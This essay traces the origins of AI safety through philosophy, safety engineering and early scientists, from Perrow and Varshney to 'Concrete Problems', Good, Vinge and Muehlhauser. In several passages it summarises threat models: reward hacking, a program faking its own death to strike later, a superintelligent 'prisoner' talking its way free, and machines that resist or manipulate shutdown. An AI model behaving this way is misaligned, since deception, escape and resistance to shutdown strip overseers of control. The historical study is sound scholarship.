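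Oxford was also not the only route into AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, was already looking into the Singularity Institute in 2011, three years before *Superintelligence* was published. The philosophy account therefore explains Ord's interest in AI safety better than Karnofsky's.

### A source or a second home?

Bostrom was warning about AI and organising transhumanists before he worked at Oxford, so he did not get this worry from Oxford's moral philosophers. But he had also studied philosophy before he joined the Extropians, and he could take part in both communities at once.

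Bostrom's 2002 paper drew on both. He presented an early version at a gathering of Eric Drexler's Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, and thanked Robin Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments. He also thanked Leslie for comments and Singer for discussions. Bostrom (2009) counted Leslie's book among the few serious works on existential risk, though he gave its estimate as 30%, not the 40% in Leslie's article.

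The paper draws more on transhumanism than a reader of Parfit might expect. One of its four kinds of existential disaster is a "crunch", in which human life continues but people permanently lose the chance to become posthuman. A peaceful and happy world that never developed the technology to become posthuman would count as a disaster on this definition. Parfit's comparison does not imply that, since the billion years he had in mind could be years of ordinary human life.

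The idea that machines might destroy humanity began elsewhere and later took hold at Oxford. But philosophy was a source of the claim that extinction is far worse than other catastrophes, and of the sense of duty that brought people like Ord to the subject. Oxford also paid people to work on these ideas and lent them academic respectability.

### Does AI risk need longtermism?

About eight billion people are alive today, so a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within a few decades amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Singer's principle is enough to make this reduction important, and so is the ordinary belief that governments should protect their people.

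Longtermism mattered more when the danger seemed remote. In 2002 Bostrom argued that even a probability of about 1% would make existential risk worth very serious attention, because so much was at stake. Someone who expected dangerous AI only in the next century could not argue that it threatened most people then alive, so they had to appeal to some concern for later generations.

In reply to Torres, Brennan says the disagreement over whether to worry more about AI or climate change is about facts and has little to do with philosophy. This is mostly right, but philosophy matters more to the question of how long to delay AI. Suppose, very generously, that safe AI would prevent every death from disease and old age. About 60 million people die each year, so someone who counts only people now alive should accept a year's delay only if it reduces the risk of extinction by about three quarters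 of a percentage point. The arithmetic in "Astronomical Waste" would justify the same delay for a reduction of a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

Longtermism also affects which disasters to prepare for. If only people alive today matter, an AI-assisted pandemic that killed half of humanity would be about half as bad as extinction. For Parfit, it would be a tiny fraction as bad as extinction, provided the survivors recovered.

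## The engineering account: system safety and reliable machine learning

According to the engineering account, technical AI safety grew out of older work in engineering, sociology and statistics, and owes little to arguments about superintelligence. Wanting machines not to hurt people doesn't require a view about future generations, and engineers and sociologists were studying how dangerous technology fails long before anyone founded an institute for AI risk. By then, statisticians were also studying why predictions go wrong on unfamiliar data.

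### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Several small faults there, including a valve that stuck open and an indicator that misled the operators about it, combined in a way nobody had foreseen. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that some systems will produce such accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so problems in one department rarely spread to others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow called its accidents "normal", even if they are rare.

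Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. His theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and a plant that has run safely for forty years may just have been lucky.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is more hopeful. She investigated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software. Her version of system safety treats accidents as failures of control and uses feedback loops, an idea from cybernetics. Engineers first decide what must never happen, such as a full-strength beam reaching an unprotected patient. Someone or something then has to enforce that limit, which requires accurate information about what the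 machine is doing. Control can fail because the software is faulty, but also because a company ignores complaints or a regulator does not check.

Leveson also insists that a reliable system can be unsafe. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and switched off the engines. No part had broken, so testing each part separately would not have revealed the danger. Wiener's bottle factory fails in a similar way.

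### Varshney's definition

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied ideas from safety engineering to programs that learn from data. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, took no side on whether such programs would surpass human intelligence. Either way, they would be components of larger systems, which might need to be engineered for safety.

Varshney defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. Only sufficiently severe outcomes count as harmful, such as a wrong medical diagnosis but not a badly compressed video. Risk is the expected severity of outcomes when their probabilities are known. Uncertainty means people don't know the probabilities because they lack knowledge they could in principle obtain.

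Standard machine learning deals with risk. A developer looks for a model *h* that minimises

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

where X is the input, Y is the right answer and L is a penalty for the difference between the prediction and the right answer. Nobody knows the true distribution of X and Y, so the developer minimises the average penalty on a set of training examples instead. With enough examples this average comes close to R(h), provided that they come from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use.

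That condition may not hold, and rare cases may be missing from the examples altogether. A low average is also little comfort to a patient who receives one diagnosis, and it is wrong. Varshney therefore took four strategies from engineering and looked for their equivalents in machine learning:

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard, as when an airship's builders avoid hydrogen. A developer can use a model that people can understand, and leave out inputs that do not cause the outcome.
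- **Safety reserves** allow for more strain than anyone expects. A developer can choose the model with the best worst case instead of the best average.
- **Safe fail** means that a system stays safe when it stops working, like a circuit with a fuse. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
- **Procedural safeguards** include audits, training and warnings.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two diagnostic models. The first is wrong for 2% of patients like those in its training data and 20% of other patients. The second is wrong for 4% and 8%. If 95% of the hospital's patients resemble those in the training data, the first model makes fewer mistakes overall, 2.9% against 4.2%. But someone who distrusts the 95% figure has good reason to prefer the second. Varshney's formula refines this slightly by comparing each model with the best one that could have been built for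 the patients who actually arrive.

Safe fail is hard to implement because a model may seem confident without good reason in regions where it had no training examples. Developers often assume that a model is least certain near the boundary between two answers, but in those regions the boundary's position is a guess. Varshney recommended that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

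Varshney also treated discrimination as a safety problem, since a safety factor can limit how much higher the risk of harm is for a protected group than for others. The later division between AI safety and AI ethics would make little sense under this definition. *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer follow-up from October 2016, kept the same definition.

### Unfamiliar data and hostile data

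Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it handles in use. They had a partial remedy by 2000. If the inputs become more or less common but the right answer for each input stays the same, a developer can weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is how common the input x was in training and p\* is how common it will be in use. If night-time pictures make up 10% of a driving system's training data but half of the images it will process on the road, each one gets a weight of five.

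The method fails on cases missing from the training data because it has no examples of them to reweight. It also depends on an assumption that nobody can check without correct answers from the new setting.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model fail. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers add such images to the training data with the correct labels. The problem matters to anyone who uses image recognition where an attacker might interfere, whether or not they expect machines to become more intelligent than people.

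### "Concrete Problems" as a test case

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) did more than any other paper to bring AI safety into machine learning. It dealt with accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had one task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It proposed five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

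| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier work in other fields | Counterpart in writing on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | The "frame problem" in early AI; harm to third parties in economics | The paperclip maximiser, which destroys what its goal leaves out |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Goodhart's law in economics, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target | A machine that seizes control of its own reward |
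| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody can check every decision | Learning from partly labelled data | People trying to supervise a machine more intelligent than they are |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | Control theory and robot helicopters | Bostrom's warning that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe by trial and error |
| Distribution shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | Statistics and econometrics | A machine that behaves well while it is weak and changes once it is powerful |

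The engineering account explains the last two problems very well. Amodei and colleagues reviewed extensive earlier research on both, and called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five. Engineers could already program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, but such rules work only if someone has anticipated every danger. The superintelligence arguments set beside these two problems are only parallels, since Amodei and colleagues don't cite any of them as sources for either one.

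The other three problems have more mixed origins. Reward hacking had turned up in ordinary research. In one case, an evolutionary program meant to produce a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues also mention advertising software that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still. But they acknowledge that there was less earlier work on wrong objectives, and much of what they cite came from people worried about superintelligence. They refer to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute on side effects, and to Daniel Dewey, who had also worked there, on machines that tamper with their own rewards. They cite Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky on SL4, for related ideas about preventing such tampering. Their main proposal on oversight draws heavily on an informal essay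 by one of the six authors, Paul Christiano.

Roytburg and Miller say that "Concrete Problems" turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research agenda. They support this by linking side effects to the paperclip maximiser, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and oversight to the supervision of superintelligence. They offer no such link for safe exploration or distribution shift, the problems with the longest history in other fields, so their account fits three of the paper's five problems.

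### Ties and references

The six authors were machine-learning researchers, but several had connections to people discussed in earlier sections. Dario Amodei had joined Holden Karnofsky's 2011 call about the Singularity Institute. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano. The acknowledgements thank Karnofsky, Toby Ord and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, along with leading AI researchers such as Peter Norvig and Ian Goodfellow. Being thanked for a discussion is good evidence that these people were in contact with the authors, but not that they agreed with them.

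The references in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" count against the claim that AI safety descends from system safety. None of the 170 is to Perrow, Leveson or Varshney. The paper cites a blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, one of its own authors, when it remarks that accidents arise in almost any engineering discipline. It does mention Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 call to formalise a law of robotics, and it praises engineers who had mathematically verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but it says that this verification work had not focused much on modern machine learning.

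Amodei and colleagues cite eleven works in their paragraph on the "futurist community", including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and papers from MIRI. They describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and say that it, too, had not focused much on modern systems. So they knew this literature and wanted some distance from it.

The paper also leaves out the main idea of system safety. It classifies accidents by what went wrong in the technical design, such as the objective or the training data. Leveson would also ask who approved the robot, what pressure they were under and whether anyone listened to the office staff. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects of each that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

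Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents usefully without extreme scenarios. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), a post announcing the paper, criticised most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". *Concrete AI safety problems*, OpenAI's announcement by Christiano and Brockman, said that many of the problems were not new. These statements support the engineering account, but the authors also had a reason to emphasise the practical side. Conn (2016), interviewing Amodei for the Future of Life Institute in *Transcript*, recalled that researchers at White House meetings that summer had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

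In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) observe that most research relevant to human extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those. They cite "Concrete Problems" in support. A paper that says little about superintelligence may therefore still have been influenced by fear of it. But this also makes that influence hard to disprove, so evidence such as Christiano's grant and the citations to Armstrong is much more useful than guesses about researchers' private fears.

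### A review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) looked at a much larger sample. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following citations from eleven influential papers, including "Concrete Problems". They kept 383 after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, did not express a need for safe AI or applied only to a narrow field.

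They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. Other large groups concerned a lack of monitoring and systems built to the wrong specification. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included papers on machines that modify themselves or resist correction, and a few directly about existential risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and is a natural extension of older work on technological safety. They liken research on noisy data to reliability engineering, and training agents in simulations to using flight simulators. They worry that treating existential risk as the whole subject drives away researchers who doubt that risk, and may also make them resist safety measures. They still regard existential risk as an important area of research.

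The review is good evidence that a lot of safety-related research has nothing to do with extinction, but some of that breadth comes from the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and a paper on classifying mislabelled data could be included even if its authors never saw themselves as working in AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical discussion, where much of the work on superintelligence appeared.

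The claim about ancestry is weaker than the claim about breadth, because reliability engineers and machine-learning researchers both want systems that work under difficult conditions and could have developed similar methods independently.

### How the field describes itself

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examined how researchers and organisations describe the field's purpose. They count the definition in "Concrete Problems" among the many that cover any harm from AI, but found that in practice people often reserve the name "AI safety" for work on catastrophic risks. The AI Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists mainly because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced.

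Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that this narrower usage is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They cite a statement from MIRI about why the research matters, which shows how MIRI understood the subject but not who used the phrase first. A better clue comes from Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that what they called reducing accident risk was often called "AI safety" in public discussion. They evidently adopted a name already in use and applied it to problems that more of their colleagues would take seriously.

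*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) shows how thoroughly the two traditions had mixed five years later. Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had co-written "Concrete Problems", were also co-authors of this paper. It uses the language of safety engineering, describing robustness as withstanding hazards and monitoring as identifying them. Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that its definition of the field emphasises long-term and "long-tail" risks, which they take to mean roughly catastrophic ones.

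Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the idea that AI safety is simply a branch of safety engineering, because that definition would exclude research on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license powerful models. They also think that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of an AI that pursues its own goals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the milder claim that methods from software safety engineering partly apply to AI but are not enough.

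They would rather define AI safety as all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including discrimination and invasions of privacy. This is a proposal about what the field should become, so someone could accept it and still believe the field began with fears of superintelligence.

### Ancestor or neighbour?

Technical AI safety grew partly out of machine-learning research on unfamiliar data and safe exploration. "Concrete Problems" cites this research at length, and some of the same people did both kinds of work. Steinhardt had published on estimating a model's errors without labelled data, and Amodei on speech recognition, where systems trained on clear recordings often make confident errors on noisy ones. The research would probably have continued even if nobody had worried about superintelligence, but it might not have become known as AI safety.

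Perrow and Leveson seem to have worked in a neighbouring field whose ideas reached AI safety later. *Studying People to Study AI* says that AI safety expanded to include system safety in response to criticism of its narrowness, and the works it cites for this date from 2022 and 2023. At least one attempt to connect the fields came earlier. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" in 2013, but they were already worried about general AI when they turned to engineering for help.

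Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data cannot settle the question because they begin in 2020, but they could help show whether the two traditions have since become a single community. The study currently groups the traditions together, since its 114 keywords for safety include both "distributional shift" and "existential risk". Separating researchers who use only the first kind of term from those who use the second, then counting how often the two groups write together, would show how far the robustness researchers have joined the people worried about extinction.

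## Did the early scientists shape the field, or were they adopted later?

In 1949 the British physicist Douglas Hartree advised programmers to take a "machine's-eye view" of their instructions. An unexpected negative number might make a calculation go wrong. A human operator would have seen what to do almost without thinking, but the machine could only follow its instructions literally. This is a good early statement of the alignment problem, but there is no sign that anyone in AI safety learned it from Hartree. The quotation turned up in the comments on a history of the subject posted on LessWrong in 2012, when people there were looking for forerunners.

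Wiener, Turing and Good may be forerunners of the same kind. They wrote decades before the field existed, but the scientific account of its origins is correct only if their worry also influenced the field.

### Four tests of influence

To show that an early text influenced a later writer, a historian can apply four tests:

- **Access:** the later writer had seen the text, or a work that quoted it.
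- **Early citation:** the later writer cited it before there was a field that might want ancestors. The founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 is a convenient cut-off.
- **Borrowed idea:** the later writer took over something specific, such as a mechanism or an example. A general unease about machines does not count.
- **Difference:** without the text, the later writer would plausibly have written something else.

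Citations are the easiest evidence to check, but writers cite books they barely used and forget to cite books that changed their minds, so a missing citation is only weak evidence against influence. The most important test is whether the field would have developed differently without the early scientists. Nobody can settle that with certainty, because it depends on events that never happened.

The works most worth checking are those that carried the worry into the new field. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) gave the transhumanist mailing lists one of their main subjects. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) argued that machines might surpass people within a few decades, and *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. Stuart Russell and his colleagues wrote the other two works in the table.

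| Work | Early scientists it relies on | Use it makes of them |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Good's 1965 paper; no reference to Turing or Wiener | Quotes the intelligence explosion, then criticises Good for stopping there |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Names none of the three in its text | Argues for a similar feedback loop, mostly from computer hardware |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Good's 1965 paper | Quotes the same passage as perhaps the first statement of the idea |
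| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 | Wiener's 1960 paper | Opens with the sentence about purpose |
| *Human Compatible*, 2019 | Turing's 1951 warning and Wiener's 1960 paper | Presents the worry as old and the fault as one of design |

Among the five works, Good first appears in 1993 and Wiener only in 2016. This fits the hypothesis that Good's work reached the field early, through Vinge and the transhumanists, while Wiener's sentence about purpose became a standard quotation only in the 2010s. Five works are too few to prove this, but there is other evidence, some of which complicates the hypothesis.

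### Good's route through Vinge

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Nine of the thirty sources it lists are works of fiction. Vinge quoted Good's famous passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, which later admirers often left out. He then complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

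Vinge also explained why he did not expect a superintelligent machine to be docile. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Strict rules would not help much either, he thought, because they would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines without them. So Vinge took a specific idea from Good and argued with it, which is better evidence of influence than a respectful mention.

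But Vinge may have reached his conclusion without Good. The first story he sold in the United States, published in 1966, was about amplifying intelligence and touched on how radically that might change the world. He first used the word "singularity" in his own sense on a conference panel in 1982. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper, and that people who think about technical progress mostly run into the idea independently.

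One of Vinge's notes from 1993 slightly complicates this account. He clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s of Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, but he could not find the source and asked readers for help. He had therefore met at least one of Good's ideas about superior beings decades before he wrote the essay, though he may have read the 1965 paper much later. Burden and colleagues describe the essay fairly when they write that Vinge draws heavily on Good, but this would be too strong as a claim about where Vinge got the idea.

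Good's passage probably had more effect on Vinge's readers. In 1998 Robin Hanson invited Eliezer Yudkowsky and 33 other people to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen did, and the discussion continued on the Extropians' list. Max More's comments prompted Yudkowsky to begin a long document called "Coding a Transhuman AI", because he thought More underestimated how different an AI would be from a person. *Creating Friendly AI* was one of its sequels.

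By 1998 Yudkowsky was discussing an essay that quoted Good at length, so he had access to Good's ideas. Vinge was clearly the larger influence, though, since a page of Vinge's had already converted him. As late as January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, the subject had no major works to cite. Luke Muehlhauser later named more than thirty works that *Creating Friendly AI* could have cited, including three by Good.

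One of the three was Good's 1970 call for an association to study the dangers. Another was a 1982 proposal for a machine that would work out general theories from discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people called ethical. The proposal resembles some later work on teaching machines human values, but resemblance alone does not meet any of the four tests.

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom repeated Good's idea that AIs would help to build better AIs, without naming Good. He also used the phrase "weak superintelligence", which he said others had used, for a mind like a human one but much faster. Vinge had called the same thing "weak superhumanity". Bostrom thanked Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney, who had all belonged to the Extropians' list.

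Most of the paper's argument, however, rests on hardware. If processor speeds kept doubling every 18 months, an AI would think twice as fast after 18 months even if nobody improved its software. AIs could also copy skills from one another without repeating the training. Neither point depends on a machine that designs better machines. Bostrom used an estimate of the brain's computing power by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Vinge had also relied on Moravec for the trend in hardware. So Moravec seems to have shaped this paper more directly than Wiener, Turing or Good.

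Muehlhauser is the clearest case of Good changing someone's mind. He read Good's passage about ultraintelligence before he knew the words "transhumanism" or "the Singularity", thought it was probably correct, and concluded that it changed everything. He began running the institute in 2011. A scientist's paragraph could therefore draw people in without help from the subculture, although the institute was more than ten years old when he took charge.

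### Wiener's other readers

The timeline of early ideas that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog in 2012 has one entry for Turing and three for Good, but none for Wiener. Muehlhauser had research assistants and was looking for this kind of text, so the absence of Wiener's sentence would be surprising if it had been a familiar quotation at the institute.

Russell probably made Wiener's sentence famous. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, dates the start of Russell's public warnings to 2013, three years before the paper that opens with Wiener's words.

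Others had been reading Wiener in the meantime. In "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974), the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi discussed what he called Wiener's "slave paradox", that people want machines to be both independent and subservient. Versenyi thought that a perfectly safe robot would need to know exactly what we want, now and in every future situation. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do not avoid this problem, because a robot that must never harm people has to know what harms them. A robot built and programmed exactly like a human might know this, but Versenyi thought it would be much less useful.

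Versenyi came close to the modern alignment problem by drawing on Wiener. But academic work on the morality of machines and the mailing-list discussions of superintelligence developed with little contact. Muehlhauser called this a significant communication gap, and it may explain why the new field did not benefit from Wiener's intellectual following.

It is harder to tell whether Wiener influenced the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's story "True Names", Minsky warned that powerful servants may misinterpret our goals if we leave the means to them. His examples included the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, both of which Wiener had used. Minsky worked at MIT, where Wiener had taught, and may well have picked them up from him. But both tales were famous, and anyone looking for a story about a badly worded wish might choose them. If Minsky did get them from Wiener,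 some of Vinge's readers in the 1980s encountered Wiener's point without his name attached.

| Possible influence | Access | Early citation | Borrowed idea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on Vinge | Yes, by 1993 | Yes | The intelligence explosion | Small: Vinge already had a similar idea |
| Vinge on Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, in the 1998 discussion | The singularity | Large, by Yudkowsky's own account |
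| Good on Bostrom | Likely by 1998, certain by 2014 | Not in the 1998 text | The feedback loop, later the term | Moderate at most |
| Wiener on Russell | Yes, by 2016 | None known for the 1960 paper | The danger of a wrong purpose | Mainly in how he explained the problem |
| Turing on Russell | Yes, by 2019 | None known for the 1951 warning | Machines taking control | Small: a precedent for a worry he already had |

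The judgment about Wiener and Russell could be wrong, because Russell's wider complaint, that AI researchers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, closely resembles Wiener's. Russell may have learned more from him than a quotation. The 2016 paper builds on an existing technique, in which a machine infers a person's goals from behaviour, and its mathematics doesn't depend on the quotation that opens it. Turing's influence may also be larger than it looks, because he talked with Good about intelligent machines. Good wrote in 1951 that a machine would probably surpass us intellectually once it could do its own programming. The published texts don't show how much of that came from Turing.

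### Muehlhauser makes a canon

Muehlhauser's timeline has thirteen dated entries, from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993. He chose ideas that were significant and new when they appeared, whether or not anyone later in the field had read them. He also wrote that the ideas developed gradually as they "passed from mind to mind". This is plausible, but a list of first appearances cannot establish it.

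Muehlhauser's descriptions show more plainly that he was working backwards, from Nick Bostrom's terms to earlier examples of them. In a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, robots with orders to protect people from harm end up interfering in every part of life. Muehlhauser filed it under "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for carrying out an instruction in a way that the person who gave it would hate. He found another of Bostrom's terms, the "treacherous turn", in a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan, in which a computer program fakes its own death to gather strength in secret before turning on people. For both terms Muehlhauser cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, two years before it was published.

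Muehlhauser did this openly, labelling the terms as Bostrom's and inviting corrections. He also acknowledged that he had had a slight hope of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, and that he found none. The useful ideas may have already reached him through other people, or the field may have worked them out again for itself, and his search could not show which.

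The timeline built on a longer narrative that Muehlhauser had just posted, which called Vinge a novelist. One commenter asked Muehlhauser to add that Vinge was a professor of computer science, hoping to sway sceptics, who often dismissed AI risk as something "straight out of science fiction". Vinge had in fact taught for years at San Diego State University, but the surviving version still calls him a novelist. Others complained that the narrative treated Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom like figures in a school history book, which they thought premature and likely to baffle outsiders.

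The timeline also reached funders. Open Philanthropy's website has a copy printed on 31 May 2016, the year the foundation made AI safety a focus.

### Bostrom on the pioneers' silence

Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" listed Good among its sources, along with Frank Herbert's *Dune*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced Good as the chief statistician of Turing's code-breaking team. He still credited Vinge with popularising the idea of an intelligence explosion, but said he would avoid the word "singularity" because it had gathered "techno-utopian connotations". A newcomer who learned of the idea from Bostrom's book would see it mainly as the insight of a wartime mathematician.

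Bostrom did not give the same credit to the founders of AI research. He wrote that they expected machines to match human intelligence soon, but that most of them never considered that machines might then surpass it. Most did not think their work might be risky, and they gave "no lip service" to any safety concern. He found this astonishing even by the standards of the time.

This is largely fair, but the remark about lip service goes too far. Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, had considered Wiener's warning and rejected it in print. Minsky's afterword came late, but it was a real warning from one of the field's founders.

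Their general silence is a problem for the scientific account, in which the concern passed from Wiener, Turing and Good into mainstream AI research. If Bostrom is even roughly right, most of the profession did not pass it on, and a novelist and the subscribers to a few mailing lists kept it going until researchers such as Russell took it up in the 2010s.

### An old worry and a new field

Burden and colleagues come close to a compromise between the scientific account and its rivals. They treat most thought about the problem before 2000 as speculation, but say it had "a profound influence" on later thinkers, and they date formal work to the 2000s. On this view, a new and marginal field took up an old and respectable concern.

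The off switch illustrates the difference between the concern and the field. In 1970 Good described how a machine might choose its own operators so that nobody would turn it off. Much later Nate Soares and colleagues turned this worry into a problem about the values, or "utilities", that a machine assigns to outcomes, which other researchers could work on. According to Burden and colleagues, a machine that values being shut down too little will resist it, while one that values it too highly will try to make people press the button. A machine exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go extremely well.

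AI safety was also "marginal" for a long time. Burden and colleagues recall that the astronomer Martin Rees, who took human extinction seriously enough to write a book about it, placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at the visionary fringe or beyond it. *Diary of a Doomer* recounts AI researchers dismissing *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". *03*, Asterisk's 2023 issue about AI, says that in January of that year its editors had expected their main task to be convincing anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers". This is an insider's admission, since Open Philanthropy funded the magazine. By then, though, the community had far more money and many more researchers than in 2000.

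"Respectable" is the weak part of the compromise. Wiener, Turing and Good were eminent, but their worry became respectable only much later. Their colleagues did not treat it as a serious subject, and as late as 1981 Samuel called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". The compromise also overstates the break between old and new, because Good's argument passed from one to the other through Vinge.

### Evidence that would settle it

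A fuller count of citations would be the easiest improvement. It should include *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on the risks of AI, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. A reference to Wiener's 1960 paper in any of the three works from before 2010 would date his first appearance in the field's literature at least eight years earlier. Plotting citations of Wiener's paper by year and discipline would also help. If the late-adoption hypothesis is right, AI safety researchers should rarely cite it before about 2013, while philosophers and historians of cybernetics should cite it throughout.

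The Extropians' archive allows a harder test. In April 2012 Wei Dai noticed that the site hosting the messages was set to block search engines, so he made a copy and submitted it to Google. Anyone can now search the messages for the scientists' names. If a subscriber deliberately quoted Wiener in 1997, that would badly damage the hypothesis. If several subscribers had found Good's work for themselves, that would weaken the claim that they learned of him through Vinge. The private messages from the list's first years might matter even more, but opening them would require the consent of everyone who took part.

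Vinge's 1983 column on the subject in the magazine *Omni* and any record of the 1982 panel would be worth checking for mentions of Good. If he mentioned Good in either, he knew the argument at least ten years before the famous essay. Early drafts of the 2016 paper would show whether Wiener's sentence was there from the start or was added just before submission, and Russell could say when he first read the sentence.

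The biggest gap in the evidence is unrecorded conversation. Muehlhauser mentions that people at MIT's AI laboratory discussed these dangers before the mailing lists existed, and that nobody recorded what they said. Wiener worked at MIT until his death in 1964. Letters or memoirs from the laboratory could show that his ideas reached the transhumanists in ways that citations don't show.

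## Who reached the worry without transhumanist contacts?

Some of the talk at MIT did reach print. *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, quotes Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist there, on his fears. Fredkin expected machines with goals of their own to arrive whatever people did, and thought it would be very hard to keep one as a slave if it was a million times smarter than its owner. He did not think people could rely on pulling the plug, because the machine could make sure nobody ever did, perhaps by occasionally providing a cure for a disease. He told McCorduck, "I can't persuade anyone else in the field to worry this way."

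This was seven years before Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute and nine years before the first issue of *Extropy*, so Fredkin could not have gotten the worry from either. If many people were in his position, the subculture account explains less than it seems to.

### What counts as independence

An independent case should meet three conditions:

- **A date.** The person said it at a known time, preferably in print, since people's memories of their own foresight tend to improve.
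- **No documented contact.** Nothing links the person to the Extropians, the Foresight Institute, the Singularity Institute or the authors they read most, such as Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.
- **An argument from elsewhere.** The reasoning does not come from those networks.

A case is partly dependent if the person drew on the networks but added a substantial argument or judgment of their own. It is dependent if the person would probably not have spoken up without the networks, and unknown if there is too little evidence to tell.

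Anyone writing before the mid-1980s passes the contact test easily, because there was hardly any transhumanist network to contact. Passing is much weaker evidence of independence after about 2000, because people could read the arguments online without leaving a trace. The grades also measure independence only from transhumanists, so someone who took the idea from Wiener or a novel can still count as independent.

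The table includes three writers from outside the English-speaking world: Karel Čapek, the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem, and Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona who wrote *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018).

| Case | Danger described | Link to the networks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, 1863 | Machines become our masters | None possible | Independent |
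| Karel Čapek, 1920 | Robots exterminate humanity | None possible | Independent |
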